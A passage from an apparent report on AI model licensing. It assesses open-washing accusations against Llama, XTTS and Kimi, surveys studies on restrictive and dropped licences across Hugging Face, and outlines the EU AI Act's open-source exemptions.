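Long before that, the firm may have to explain itself to a customer or investor. Large customers often ask a supplier to guarantee that it has the rights to everything in its product, and a firm selling XTTS narration can't honestly do so. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, recommends checking the licensing history of any model that comes through an intermediary and planning for changes in its terms or availability. Cooley also warns that companies running a model themselves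 may have no developer to cover their legal losses. Companies running XTTS certainly have none, so a firm starting a new product has little reason to choose it over a speech model under Apache 2.0.

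## The accusation of open-washing

Critics accuse a developer of open-washing when it calls a release open, or open source, and the licence or the contents don't justify that description. The complaint is about the description, since developers may publish weights on whatever terms they like.

### From a Berlin slogan to AI models

Michelle Thorne, who took part in a series of discussions on open culture in Berlin, defined "openwashing" in March 2009 as "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". Thorne modelled the word on "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Two early targets did not involve software licences. One was Berlin's marketing campaign, whose terms of use contradicted its slogan, "be open. be free. be Berlin". In June, Thorne added Coca-Cola's "Open Happiness" advertisements and predicted many more like them,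 because openness was in fashion.

People in software adopted the word within two years. RedMonk's *Openwashing* (2011) describes it as "open source software that isn't really open source enough" and gives two usual causes, profit and ignorance of how open source should work. In 2012 Red Hat, which sells open source software, accused VMware and Microsoft of open-washing their cloud products. Watters (2019), in *Openwashing*, defines the term as "an appearance of open-source and open-licensing for marketing purposes" by a company that keeps its proprietary practices. The open data writer Owen Boswarva dates that definition to 2012.

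*What is openwashing* (Masson, 2015) notes that Phil Marsosudiro coined a rival word, "fauxpen", in the same year as Thorne. Masson, who worked for the Open Source Initiative, was mainly concerned about buyers. A purchasing department knows how to check a seller's claims about ordinary software, but may not know what "based on open source" or "built on open source" commits the seller to.

By the spring of 2024 critics were already applying the term "open-washing" to AI. *The Model Openness Framework*, a March 2024 proposal for grading model releases, cited several earlier works that had used it for companies misrepresenting their models as open source. In May the New York Times explained the term to general readers in an article that Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *Some AI companies face a new accusation*. The article reported that the Linux Foundation had warned a month earlier that the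 trend "threatens to undermine the very premise of openness". The Open Source Initiative had made the same complaint about Meta's description of Llama 2 in July 2023, without using the term.

### Four premises

Critics rarely set the accusation out as an argument. It needs four premises:

1. "Open source" has a settled meaning.
2. The release does not meet it.
3. The developer uses the term, or invites people to infer it.
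4. The developer gains reputation, adoption or legal relief that the release has not earned.

None of the four premises is about intent, so a developer who honestly thinks that any downloadable model is open source can satisfy them all. Some of the mislabelling probably is honest. *The Model Openness Framework* attributes part of it to developers who don't realise that open source licences were designed for code and fit weights badly. But "washing" suggests a deliberate trick, and Watters's definition includes a marketing purpose. The premises are therefore enough to support asking a company to change its wording, but not accusing it of deception.

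### Meta's Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and described it as open source. In the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, Stefano Maffulli, then its director, welcomed the wider access but wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Initiative had asked Meta to correct its description of the model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also applauded the release but accused Meta of spreading "misinformation about the licensing of the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

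The Initiative objected to the limit on use by very large companies and to Meta's list of prohibited uses, which ruled out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure. It argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be good, citing the Linux kernel, which now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. It accepted Meta's wish to keep Llama away from competitors but objected to calling the result open source.

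Meta continued to call its models open source, introducing Llama 3 in April 2024 as "the next generation of our state-of-the-art open source large language model" (quoted by DataEthics). Maffulli later told the Financial Times that Meta was confusing users and polluting the term "open source", according to It's FOSS's *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models*.

Meta replied in October 2024, when the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company agreed with the Initiative on many things but not on the new definition. Meta argued that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that the older software definitions did not cover the complexity of current models.

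Some of Meta's critics accept part of its argument. The AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI* finds the original definition of open source software hard to apply to AI, and Maffulli, in his 2023 objection, assumed only for the sake of argument that the term could apply to a language model. Meta's reply is therefore a reasonable answer to people who fault Llama for its unpublished training data, but it doesn't answer the Initiative's objection. A licence that shut out companies with more than 700 million users would stop a spreadsheet program from being open source too, and the model's complexity doesn't explain that clause.

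The Open Source Initiative's February 2025 post *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* states that there is no need to bring up the new AI definition to judge Llama 3, because its licence already fails the old one. The post also cites the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence denies users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. It describes the newer licences as excluding everyone in the European Union "without explanation", but the exclusion covers only the multimodal models, and Meta gave European regulation as the reason.

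Meta's gain is harder to show. Most people who downloaded Llama wanted a capable free model, and would probably have downloaded it under a plainer description. The open-source label mattered more to people who never read the licence. DataEthics complains that many traditional news outlets repeated Meta's claim uncritically, and a legislator or investor who relied on those reports would have believed Meta had given away more than it had. Meta also stood to gain if the label brought relief from legal duties. On balance, the accusation holds against Llama and is much weaker in the other three cases.

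### Coqui's XTTS

Coqui's launch announcement described XTTS as the first text-to-speech foundation model "that is both open and production-quality". Calling the model "open" does not by itself establish open-washing, because the word has no agreed definition. It is more of a problem that Coqui said it was "also innovating in open source model licensing" when it introduced the CPML, a licence that forbids commercial use.

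Coqui then added in brackets that open model licensing was broken and open source licensing was not. It therefore knew that the two were different, and may have meant only that it was working on licences for models that people loosely called open source. Most readers would still have concluded that the CPML was an open source licence.

The press release two weeks later was no clearer. Under a heading about a new standard in "Open Model Licensing", Coqui presented the CPML as proof of its dedication to "transparency, collaboration, and open AI advancement", without mentioning there that the licence bars commercial use. In the same release Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, said his company loved working with "open-source AI leaders like Coqui", and went straight on to praise the XTTS release.

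Coqui had earned much of that praise. Its founders had worked on open speech software at Mozilla, and the toolkit that runs XTTS was open source. But the press release used the toolkit's goodwill to promote a model with much more restrictive licence terms.

The accusation holds against Coqui in a mild form. It rests mainly on one use of the phrase "open source model licensing" and on the company's omission of the commercial ban from a release aimed at the public. Coqui did not hide the ban from people who wanted to use the model. In the announcement itself it invited enterprises to ask for other terms, and on Hugging Face it told anyone who asked that commercial use needed a licence. Coqui could have avoided the charge by calling XTTS a free model for non-commercial use. That would have put off few hobbyists, and businesses would have learned about the restriction before they tried the model.

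In the press release, co-founder Josh Meyer compared XTTS to "Stable Diffusion for images and Llama for text". Both models had restrictive licences, but many people called them open source in 2023. Coqui was following larger developers, who had started the practice of calling such models open source.

### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 under what it called a modified MIT licence, and described the added duty to display the model's name as its "only modification". The MIT licence is one of the best known open source licences, so the name may lead people to assume that K2 is open source. RedMonk says it is not, "MIT license branding notwithstanding".

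But the accusation against K2 is weak. The label includes the word "modified", and the modification is one sentence long. Everyone below the size thresholds gets MIT rights, and it is doubtful whether the display duty breaches the Open Source Definition, so a company that took the label at face value would have been wrong about very little.

The "modified MIT" label was much more misleading on Mistral's Devstral 2 and, until MiniMax withdrew the label, on M2.7 than it was on Moonshot's Kimi K2. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the label without reading the modification. If Moonshot had called the K2 text the Kimi licence, nobody would have been misled, although the name might have attracted fewer people to the model.

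Moonshot's licence for K3 no longer has MIT in its name, and the company consistently uses the term "open weight", as Willison noted. K3 clearly fails the Open Source Definition, but Moonshot never claimed otherwise, so journalists and users who call it open source are responsible for that error.

Moonshot's use of "open weight" for K3 fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, since people can download the weights. One could still accuse Moonshot of misusing it, because the G7 ministers reserve "open weight" for models under an open source licence. But the ministers agreed their typology only two months before Moonshot released K3's weights, and it binds nobody.

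| Release | Meets the Open Source Definition? | Developer's own description | Gain from the description | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | No | "open source" | Probably considerable, in reputation | Holds |
| XTTS | No | "open", "open source model licensing" | Some, and only for a few months | Holds in a mild form |
| Kimi K2 | Disputed | Modified MIT | Slight | Weak |
| Kimi K3 | No | "open weight" | None that depends on "open source" | Fails |

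### Licence restrictions and missing data

People use "open-washing" to describe different faults. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) uses it for developers who market models under restrictive licences as open source. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) also counts models whose developers withhold the training code or data. DataEthics focuses mainly on disclosure. It relies on a 2024 paper by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University, who accuse providers of avoiding scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny by withholding information about how they trained their models.

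Restrictive licensing and withheld training data are separate charges, and a release can have one problem without the other. Gemma 4's licence restricts nobody, but the model comes without its training data, while a university could publish every file it used under a non-commercial licence. A bakery that wants a telephone assistant cares only about the licence, whereas a scientist who wants to know whether a model saw the test questions during training cares only about the data.

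The two charges also rest on different standards. The complaint about licences relies on a definition that has been in use since 1998 and that governments and large companies recognise. The complaint about data relies on the Initiative's 2024 definition or a stricter view, and the Initiative, the Free Software Foundation and Debian's developers have not agreed on a standard. A developer accused of withholding data can therefore fairly reply that experts disagree about whether it has to publish any, but one accused of restricting use while claiming to be open source has no such reply. Critics who merge the two charges, as they often do with Llama, allow the developer to respond only to the weaker one.

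Two more practices get similar names. *The Model Openness Framework* points out that people sometimes fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, which the original licence doesn't allow. The original developer is not at fault. Jewitt and Adams (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, describe people who label a model or dataset MIT or Apache but leave out the licence text and copyright notice those licences require. They argue that reuse may then fall outside the licence, leaving the user without permission. These omissions are usually careless, and the problem is more the missing documents than a misleading claim of openness.

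### Objections to the accusation

Martin Tournoij, a programmer, denies that the Initiative or anybody else gets to define "open source" for everyone. Thorne raised a similar worry about "open" in 2009, asking who controlled the right definition and noting that the Free Software Foundation looked after "free software" while nobody looked after openness. Maffulli conceded much of this in a message to the Initiative's mailing list, describing its authority as "a soft power, more carrots than sticks" (Maffulli (2023), in *Query on "delayed open source" licensing*).

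People can still misuse a word that nobody owns, however. A restaurant that calls a soup made with chicken stock "vegetarian" misleads its customers, because they share an understanding of the word. Under consumer law in the United States and Canada, the test is similarly whether an advertisement deceives people, not who owns its words. Whether "open source" is misleading therefore depends on what the audience expects. Programmers and company lawyers mostly expect permission to use the software for any purpose. The general public may expect only something free that anyone can download, so the objection has more force for a press release than for a page aimed at developers.

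The meaning of "open source" may have changed. Newspapers, politicians and developers have called Llama and similar models open source for several years, and dictionaries record how people use words, regardless of who started the usage. Critics reply that Meta did much to cause the change and shouldn't be able to defend a false description by pointing to how often it has repeated it. That is a fair criticism of Meta, but it wouldn't help someone in 2026 who wants to be understood.

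The better reply is that "open source" never fully came to mean "downloadable". DataEthics reports that Mistral started calling its models open weight after critics accused it of open-washing. Ai2 changed its description of OLMo from open source to open weight and then to "fully open". Moonshot and, more recently, Meta have also adopted "open weight". If the change in meaning were complete, these developers would have had no reason to change their wording. Mistral reverted to the looser usage in December 2025, though, when it called both Devstral 2 models open-source.

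Legal scholars and researchers also object to dividing systems into open and closed. *Unbundling AI Openness* argues that a model's weights, data and architecture matter in different ways, and that treating every system as simply open or closed leads to bad policy. This is right about openness, but "open source" has always been a narrower claim with a threshold, just as "alcohol-free" has a threshold even though drinks vary continuously in strength. If openness comes in degrees, developers have even more reason to say how open their systems are. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse draw the same conclusion and suggest scores like the energy labels on refrigerators.

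The most serious objection to the accusation is that it could make developers publish less. Developers earn little from open models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20 per cent of usage but 4 per cent of revenue. Goodwill may therefore be a large part of what a developer gets for releasing weights. If developers get abuse instead, the managers who wanted to keep the model closed will win the next argument about releasing weights, as Ryan Lee of MiniMax warned over M2.7.

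*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines. It found that these users care more about what they can do with a model, and about not depending on a company's servers, than about formal definitions of open source. They accept that they cannot retrain a large model and see little practical value in the full training pipeline. The study supports protecting the term "open source" from misuse, but recommends that critics apply the charge of open-washing more precisely.

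Critics can meet this objection by asking developers to change their wording and leave the licence alone. Changing a description takes a developer almost no effort, and plenty of hosts offered K3 even though its developer did not call it open source. The Initiative's first request to Meta, in 2023, was for a change of wording. By 2025 it was asking its supporters to press Meta to change the Llama licence itself, which is a much larger demand. Riehle (2024), in *What is “openwashing” (in software)?*, claims that supporters of community software use the word to shame companies into changing their business model. That is unfair to some of those who make the charge, but it describes the 2025 demand quite well.

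### Power over computing and data

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker make a more radical criticism, which would apply even if every developer used accurate labels. *Open (For Business)* (2023) found that "open" and "open source" in AI were often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, their 2024 article in Nature, argues that people wrongly apply to AI what they know about open source software.

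A programmer with the source code and an ordinary computer can study a program, rebuild it and compete with its author. To do the same with a large model, the programmer would also need thousands of processors, a vast collection of data and people to prepare it, which only a few companies can pay for. Publishing everything about a model therefore does not reduce those companies' power. Widder told the New York Times that "even maximally open AI systems do not allow open access to the resources" needed to democratise AI. The Nature article also warns that powerful companies use claims about openness to influence policy.

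Apertus, a Swiss language model, is a good test of this argument. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed it and published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that prepared the data, all under an open source licence. DataEthics thinks it may be the only truly open source model. Apertus shows that public bodies can train a model and publish everything, but they needed a supercomputer to do it. Anyone without such a machine can inspect and adapt Apertus, but cannot train its successor.

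The criticism is less convincing when applied to people who want to use models rather than train them from scratch. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, and although it did most of the computing itself, it didn't have to pay for the base model's original training. A small hosting company can sell K2.6 for less than Moonshot does. When anyone may use the weights, the developer loses some power, even if most of it goes to companies with their own servers. A non-commercial licence prevents even that shift in power, so the licence matters whatever one thinks about the concentration of computing.

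Widder and colleagues are also criticising a different claim from the one that accusations of open-washing target. A developer that publishes everything under Apache 2.0 can truthfully call its model open source, and exaggerates only if it adds that the release will democratise AI. Coqui's press release opened with "the mission of democratizing artificial intelligence", a goal that XTTS could not have achieved under any licence.

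### Positions in 2026

Meta has largely stopped calling its new models open source. *Life After Llama* describes the closed Muse Spark, which came out in the spring, as a pivot away from Meta's Llama strategy. When Muse Glimmer followed in August, Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, wrote that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights" under Apache 2.0, while Meta calls Glimmer "an open-weight model" on its site. Meta's term is more modest than the licence requires, because Apache 2.0 is an open source licence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called at the same time for lower American barriers to open-source models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

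Meta released the promised larger model on 15 October. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers. The model is released under Meta's own Muse Model License, "with limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. The announcement uses "open-source" only for an app that Meta had the model work on. Chen (2026) noted the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary.

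If "many developers" means fewer than all, Muse Spark Open fails the Open Source Definition, as Llama did. But Meta's description of it is accurate in the ordinary sense of "open-weight", so the accusation of open-washing that held against Llama doesn't hold here. A critic could object to the word "Open" in the model's name, but the objection would need a settled meaning for "open", which Thorne asked for and which still doesn't exist.

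Other companies have an interest in keeping "open" broad. In late July 2026, after the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. RedMonk reports that 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week, including Mistral and Microsoft, with Google and OpenAI signing a day late. Some signatories publish models under open source licences and others under restrictive ones. A ban would hurt users of both, so a broad meaning of "open" suits an argument against a ban, but it would mislead in an argument about which models deserve public money.

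The Open Source Initiative now has less reason to complain about how developers label their models, and says more about what they leave out. It accepts that open weights give users "immediate value" and free them from a particular vendor. But it maintains that weights alone don't let people properly study and change a system, and that users have reason for mistrust when they can't tell what a developer has withheld or why. On that view, Muse Glimmer also falls short of open source AI despite its Apache licence, because it was released without its training data.

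## How often models called open carry restrictions

About half of the leading downloadable models have licences that restrict their use, according to RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (June 2026). Across all of Hugging Face, the share is nearer a quarter of the models with an identifiable licence, based on figures in Jewitt, Li and colleagues' *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). Researchers have also found that many restrictions disappear when people adapt a model or build it into an application. Nobody has counted how many developers of restricted models call them open source, so these figures don't measure how common open-washing is.

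### Grading models one at a time

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse of Radboud University started grading models in July 2023 in a public table called Opening Up ChatGPT. In a 2024 paper, they surveyed more than 45 systems that generate text or images and graded each on 14 dimensions, including training data, scientific documentation and licensing. They found that many developers who used the term "open source" had released little beyond the weights.

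The table grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which opened in February 2025. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) announced it by comparing openness to press freedom, which the World Press Freedom Index measures by combining several scores for each country. The AI index likewise grades each model on 15 features in three groups: availability (data, weights and training code), documentation (papers and descriptions of the model) and access (including the licence).

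The 27 August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index ranks about 120 models, most of which generate text. The Chinese model YuLan comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. The lowest-ranked are Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Proton calls Lumo open source, but the index's review found nothing open about it.

The licence is only one of the 15 features, so a model with a restrictive licence can still rank high. Only two models rank above BLOOMZ, although it is a version of BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain uses. Llama 4 ranks ten places above Mistral Large 3, although Meta's licence excludes very large companies and Mistral's is Apache 2.0. A business that wants to know whether it may use a model should therefore check the licence entry and ignore the ranking.

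The index's founders care at least as much about training data as about licences. On the day Mistral released Mistral Large 3 and related smaller models, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing because it kept the training data secret. The post did not object to the licence, and it said that "Europe does not need more open-weight models".

The index is useful for checking one developer's claim, but it can't show how common restrictions are. The team adds models partly because their providers call them open, so the list probably contains more exaggerated claims than a random sample would.

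### The Model Openness Framework and its tool

Under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a restrictive licence disqualifies a model altogether. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, a set of slides for a talk in May, divides a release into 17 components and sorts models into three classes:

- **Class III, Open Model**: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
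- **Class II, Open Tooling Model**: all of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- **Class I, Open Science Model**: all of Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and intermediate versions of the weights.

The framework requires every component to have a licence that allows use, study, modification and redistribution for any purpose. It recommends a licence suited to each type of component but accepts others, so weights under Apache 2.0 qualify even though that licence was written for software. *MOT* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report of the talk for the Linux news site LWN, explains that a model with overly restrictive terms gets no class. BLOOMZ, third in the European index, has such terms and so should get no class.

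The Model Openness Tool is a website where people can evaluate a model against the framework, register the result and look up other models. Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who co-chairs the group behind it, presented the tool as a remedy for open-washing. According to Brockmeier, Le Hors said that people assume they may do whatever they like with anything on Hugging Face. Some fine-tune a model and republish it under a different licence, which he compared to republishing GPL software under the Apache licence.

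Le Hors's slides mention "a lot" of open-washing but give no number. The tool has a different limit from the index, because a model can fall short of Class III even if a business could use it freely. This happens when a developer publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 without describing the training data.

### Leading models by licence

RedMonk applied the G7's typology to 68 models it considered relevant. Twenty-eight were closed, meaning their developers don't release the weights. Of the other 40, half were "open weights" because they had an open source licence, and half were only "weights available" because their licences restrict use.

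None of the 40 met the G7's requirements for open source AI, with or without open data. RedMonk discusses three developers who came closer than most. IBM publishes detailed documentation of how it trains its models, but not the code. Meta has released scripts for fine-tuning Llama. In RedMonk's view, DeepSeek went furthest by publishing some but not all of its training code.

RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because it didn't think they could compete. Its finding that no model qualified is therefore partly a result of which models it chose. RedMonk asks whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can satisfy it. The question is fair for a company that wants the most capable model, but a scientist or public agency may prefer a weaker model that they can inspect fully.

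The even split between restricted and unrestricted models also depends on how one classifies borderline licences such as Kimi K2's. With only 40 models, moving two from one group to the other would change each share by five percentage points.

By early September RedMonk was tracking 96 models and described 51 per cent of them as open "in some fashion", compared with 59 per cent in June. The larger sample contained different models, so the fall doesn't show that developers had become more secretive. RedMonk didn't say how many of the downloadable models had restrictive licences.

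### Licences across Hugging Face

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than two million public models by the end of 2025. Researchers cannot read the licence for each one, so they mostly count the licence tags that uploaders add to model pages.

Jewitt and colleagues collected the tags of 1.63 million models in April 2025. Roughly a million had no licence entry. Of the approximately 605,000 entries they found, 62.8 per cent were permissive and 13.5 per cent were unclear. Another 19.0 per cent were licences written for machine learning, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL, which usually limit use in some way. Only 3.1 per cent were non-commercial. Machine-learning and non-commercial licences together make up about a quarter of the entries that were clear.

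If copyright covers the weights, a model without a licence is formally more restricted than XTTS, because nobody has permission even to try it.

Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University who worked with the Open Source Initiative, examined about 20,000 models found by searching Hugging Face for the word "open". *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025) reports that nearly 60 per cent had no licence. About 23 per cent used Apache 2.0 and about 5 per cent used MIT. Some 3 per cent used Llama licences, and 1 per cent used CC BY-NC 4.0, the licence of Voxtral TTS.

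Toscano admits that the search results were noisy. A search for "open" also finds models with OpenAI in their names, whether or not their developers call them open. Toscano put the sample at roughly a tenth of the models on Hugging Face, but the site had over two million, so it was closer to one per cent.

Toscano also examined the pages of large developers, where restrictions were much more common. Google had tagged 638 of its 1,050 models as Apache 2.0, and 329 were under the old Gemma terms. None of the 70 models on Meta's Llama page was tagged with an open source licence. These counts predate Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, which both have Apache licences.

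Most models on Hugging Face get very few downloads, so a count of uploads can give a poor idea of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weights its figures by downloads instead. It covers the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded each model's licence and what its developer had disclosed about training data.

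In 2025, 55.1 per cent of these downloads were of models with what the researchers call open-use licences, and 31.2 per cent were of models with no documented licence. Models with an acceptable-use policy accounted for 9.7 per cent, down from 14.5 per cent in 2023, and models whose licences require attribution accounted for 3.0 per cent. If these categories don't overlap, non-commercial licences covered at most about one per cent of downloads.

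Open-use licences covered 54.1 per cent of downloads in 2023 and slightly more in 2025, according to a table by Longpre and colleagues, although they write that these licences are in steep decline. The evidence for a decline in disclosure is much stronger. Models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 39.8 per cent in 2025.

In the same study, only 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025 were of models whose pages required users to accept conditions first, and sometimes to share information about themselves. For most downloads, therefore, developers have no record of the user clicking to accept the terms, which would be their best evidence of a contract if they tried to enforce those terms in an American court.

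### Restrictions that disappear downstream

People who fine-tune or compress a model usually publish the result on a new page, where they choose the licence tag themselves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licence tags in 320,065 pairs of models, one derived from the other. The tags differed in 15 per cent of the pairs, or about 48,000.

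The licence changes mostly went in one direction. For each pair of common licences, Laufer and colleagues checked which one more often replaced the other, then looked for an order of 20 licences that fitted the results. The best order agreed with 84 per cent of the changes. It begins with the Gemma terms and the licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and ends with open source and Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use. It doesn't rank the licences perfectly by strictness, since BLOOM's licence comes after the less restrictive MIT licence.

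When developers replaced the Gemma terms on a derived model, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms require anyone who distributes a derived model to pass them on. Some also replaced CC BY-NC with MIT, which removes the ban on commercial use. Some of the other changes were lawful. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model under Apache 2.0 may publish the new version under the GPL.

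Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued. Carelessness may be as much of a reason, because many people who removed a restriction may never have read it. The same study found that a derived model's description is about half as long as the original's, and that about 30 per cent of derived models have descriptions containing words such as "automatically generated".

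In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for Python programs that load any of 9,112 popular models. They compared the model's licence with the application's in the 362,424 cases where they could identify both, and found a conflict in 35.5 per cent. Usually, a permissively licensed project used a model with a machine-learning licence. In about 12,600 cases, or 3.5 per cent of all cases, a permissively licensed project used a non-commercial model.

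The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the researchers' rules for what counts as a conflict. When they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission's licensing tool to the same stage, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and an earlier research team's table gave 1.1 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these tables miss conflicts because they don't cover licences written for machine learning.

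That explains much of the gap, but Jewitt and colleagues' own rule is also open to question. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on an application licenses the application's code, and a program that loads a model by name can fetch the weights from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. They count this as a conflict because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include their terms. The figure is therefore better evidence that programmers fail to warn users about those terms than that they relicense other people's models.

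*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Of the 87,639 chains in which every item had a known licence, 37.5 per cent lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive dataset licences reached the application 95.1 per cent of the time, while each type that imposes stronger conditions, including copyleft and non-commercial licences, did so less than 7 per cent of the time.

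StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's licence. The project ai-gradio uses a model under CC BY-NC 4.0 but declares no licence, so a company that found the project on GitHub would see no sign of the ban on commercial use.

A few popular models strongly affect these percentages. The text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets and is used by 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for nearly 35,000 chains, or 15 per cent of the total. The sample is also unusual because a chain must begin with a declared dataset, and only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

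Permissive labels can be unreliable even when nobody has removed a restriction. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models tagged MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full text of the licence. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the GitHub applications in the same audit. A developer that tagged its own model MIT would struggle to sue people who relied on the tag. The risk is greater when the uploader who chose the tag didn't own the rights.

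### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models covered | Evidence about the licence | Considers disclosure of training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Open Source AI Index | About 120, some chosen because their providers call them open | Graders' assessment | Yes |
| RedMonk | 68 leading models | Licence terms | Only for the two open source tiers |
| Toscano | About 20,000 that match the word "open" | Tags | No |
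| Longpre and colleagues | 2,875 of the most downloaded | Annotators' records | Yes |
| Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 pairs of original and derived models | Tags | No |
| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | 1.63 million, with a popular subset traced into applications | Tags for models, scanned files for applications | No |

The share of models with restrictions depends mostly on which models are counted. Half of the downloadable models RedMonk looked at have restrictions, which is unsurprising because leading models are expensive to train and their developers have the most reason to want a share of the revenue. Hugging Face is full of small and adapted models whose uploaders have nothing to sell. A company choosing between the strongest models can expect restrictions about half the time, while a student browsing Hugging Face will see them less often but will frequently find no licence at all.

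Copies also distort the totals, because a popular model can appear on Hugging Face dozens of times in different sizes and formats. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) groups these copies together in a census of models under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, and counts 48 releases from 12 publishers. The census also found a model whose tag sometimes named a different licence from the one in its files.

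Tags also hide custom licences. Hugging Face has an "other" tag for licences outside its standard list, and *Don't Trust the Label* treats "other" as unknown. If a model tagged "other" has a custom licence that bans commercial use, and a programmer builds the model into an application under the MIT licence, the study would record an unknown licence becoming a known one and would not count the lost ban among the non-commercial licences. The tag-based studies therefore probably undercount restrictions in licences that developers such as Coqui write themselves.

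Researchers who also consider training data reach harsher conclusions than those who look only at licences. Mistral Large 3 counts as unrestricted in any tally of licences, but Liesenfeld considers it open-washing.

### Misled users and actual harm

No study has tested whether people who download a restricted model believe they may use it commercially. *Open AI in the Wild* comes closest, because the forum users it studied judged a release by what they could do with the weights. But people who run models at home and discuss them online are among the least likely to be misled, and a small firm's first developer may know much less. Researchers could find out by showing users a model's page and asking what they think the licence allows.

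The GitHub studies didn't check whether applications made money, so it is also unclear how much forbidden use follows when a restriction is dropped. A student who uses a non-commercial model in a class project and puts an MIT licence on the code may never break the model's terms, but a company that later copies the project might break them.

Evidence of financial loss comes from falsely labelled training data, not from restrictions on a model's weights. *Don't Trust the Label* cites Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label. Anthropic, one of the companies that trained on it, paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The court had held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

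## What the EU AI Act counts as a free and open-source licence

A developer who wrongly calls a model open source usually risks only criticism, but in the European Union a model's licence can also affect the developer's legal duties. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, waives some of those duties for models under a "free and open-source" licence. Under the interpretation of the European Commission, which enforces these rules, the licences of XTTS, Llama and Kimi K3 don't qualify, Apache 2.0 does, and Kimi K2's licence probably does.

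### What a developer gains

The duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU. The Commission counts uploading it to a public site such as Hugging Face as an offer. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider, and Article 54 adds one for providers from outside the EU.

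| Duty | If the licence qualifies |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request (Article 53(1)(a)) | Falls away |
| Give companies that build products on the model the information they need (Article 53(1)(b)) | Falls away |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders' opt-outs from data mining (Article 53(1)(c)) | Remains |
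| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Remains |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54) | Falls away |

Article 53(2) waives the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) waives the duty to appoint an authorised representative (*Article 54*). To qualify for either exemption, a provider must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

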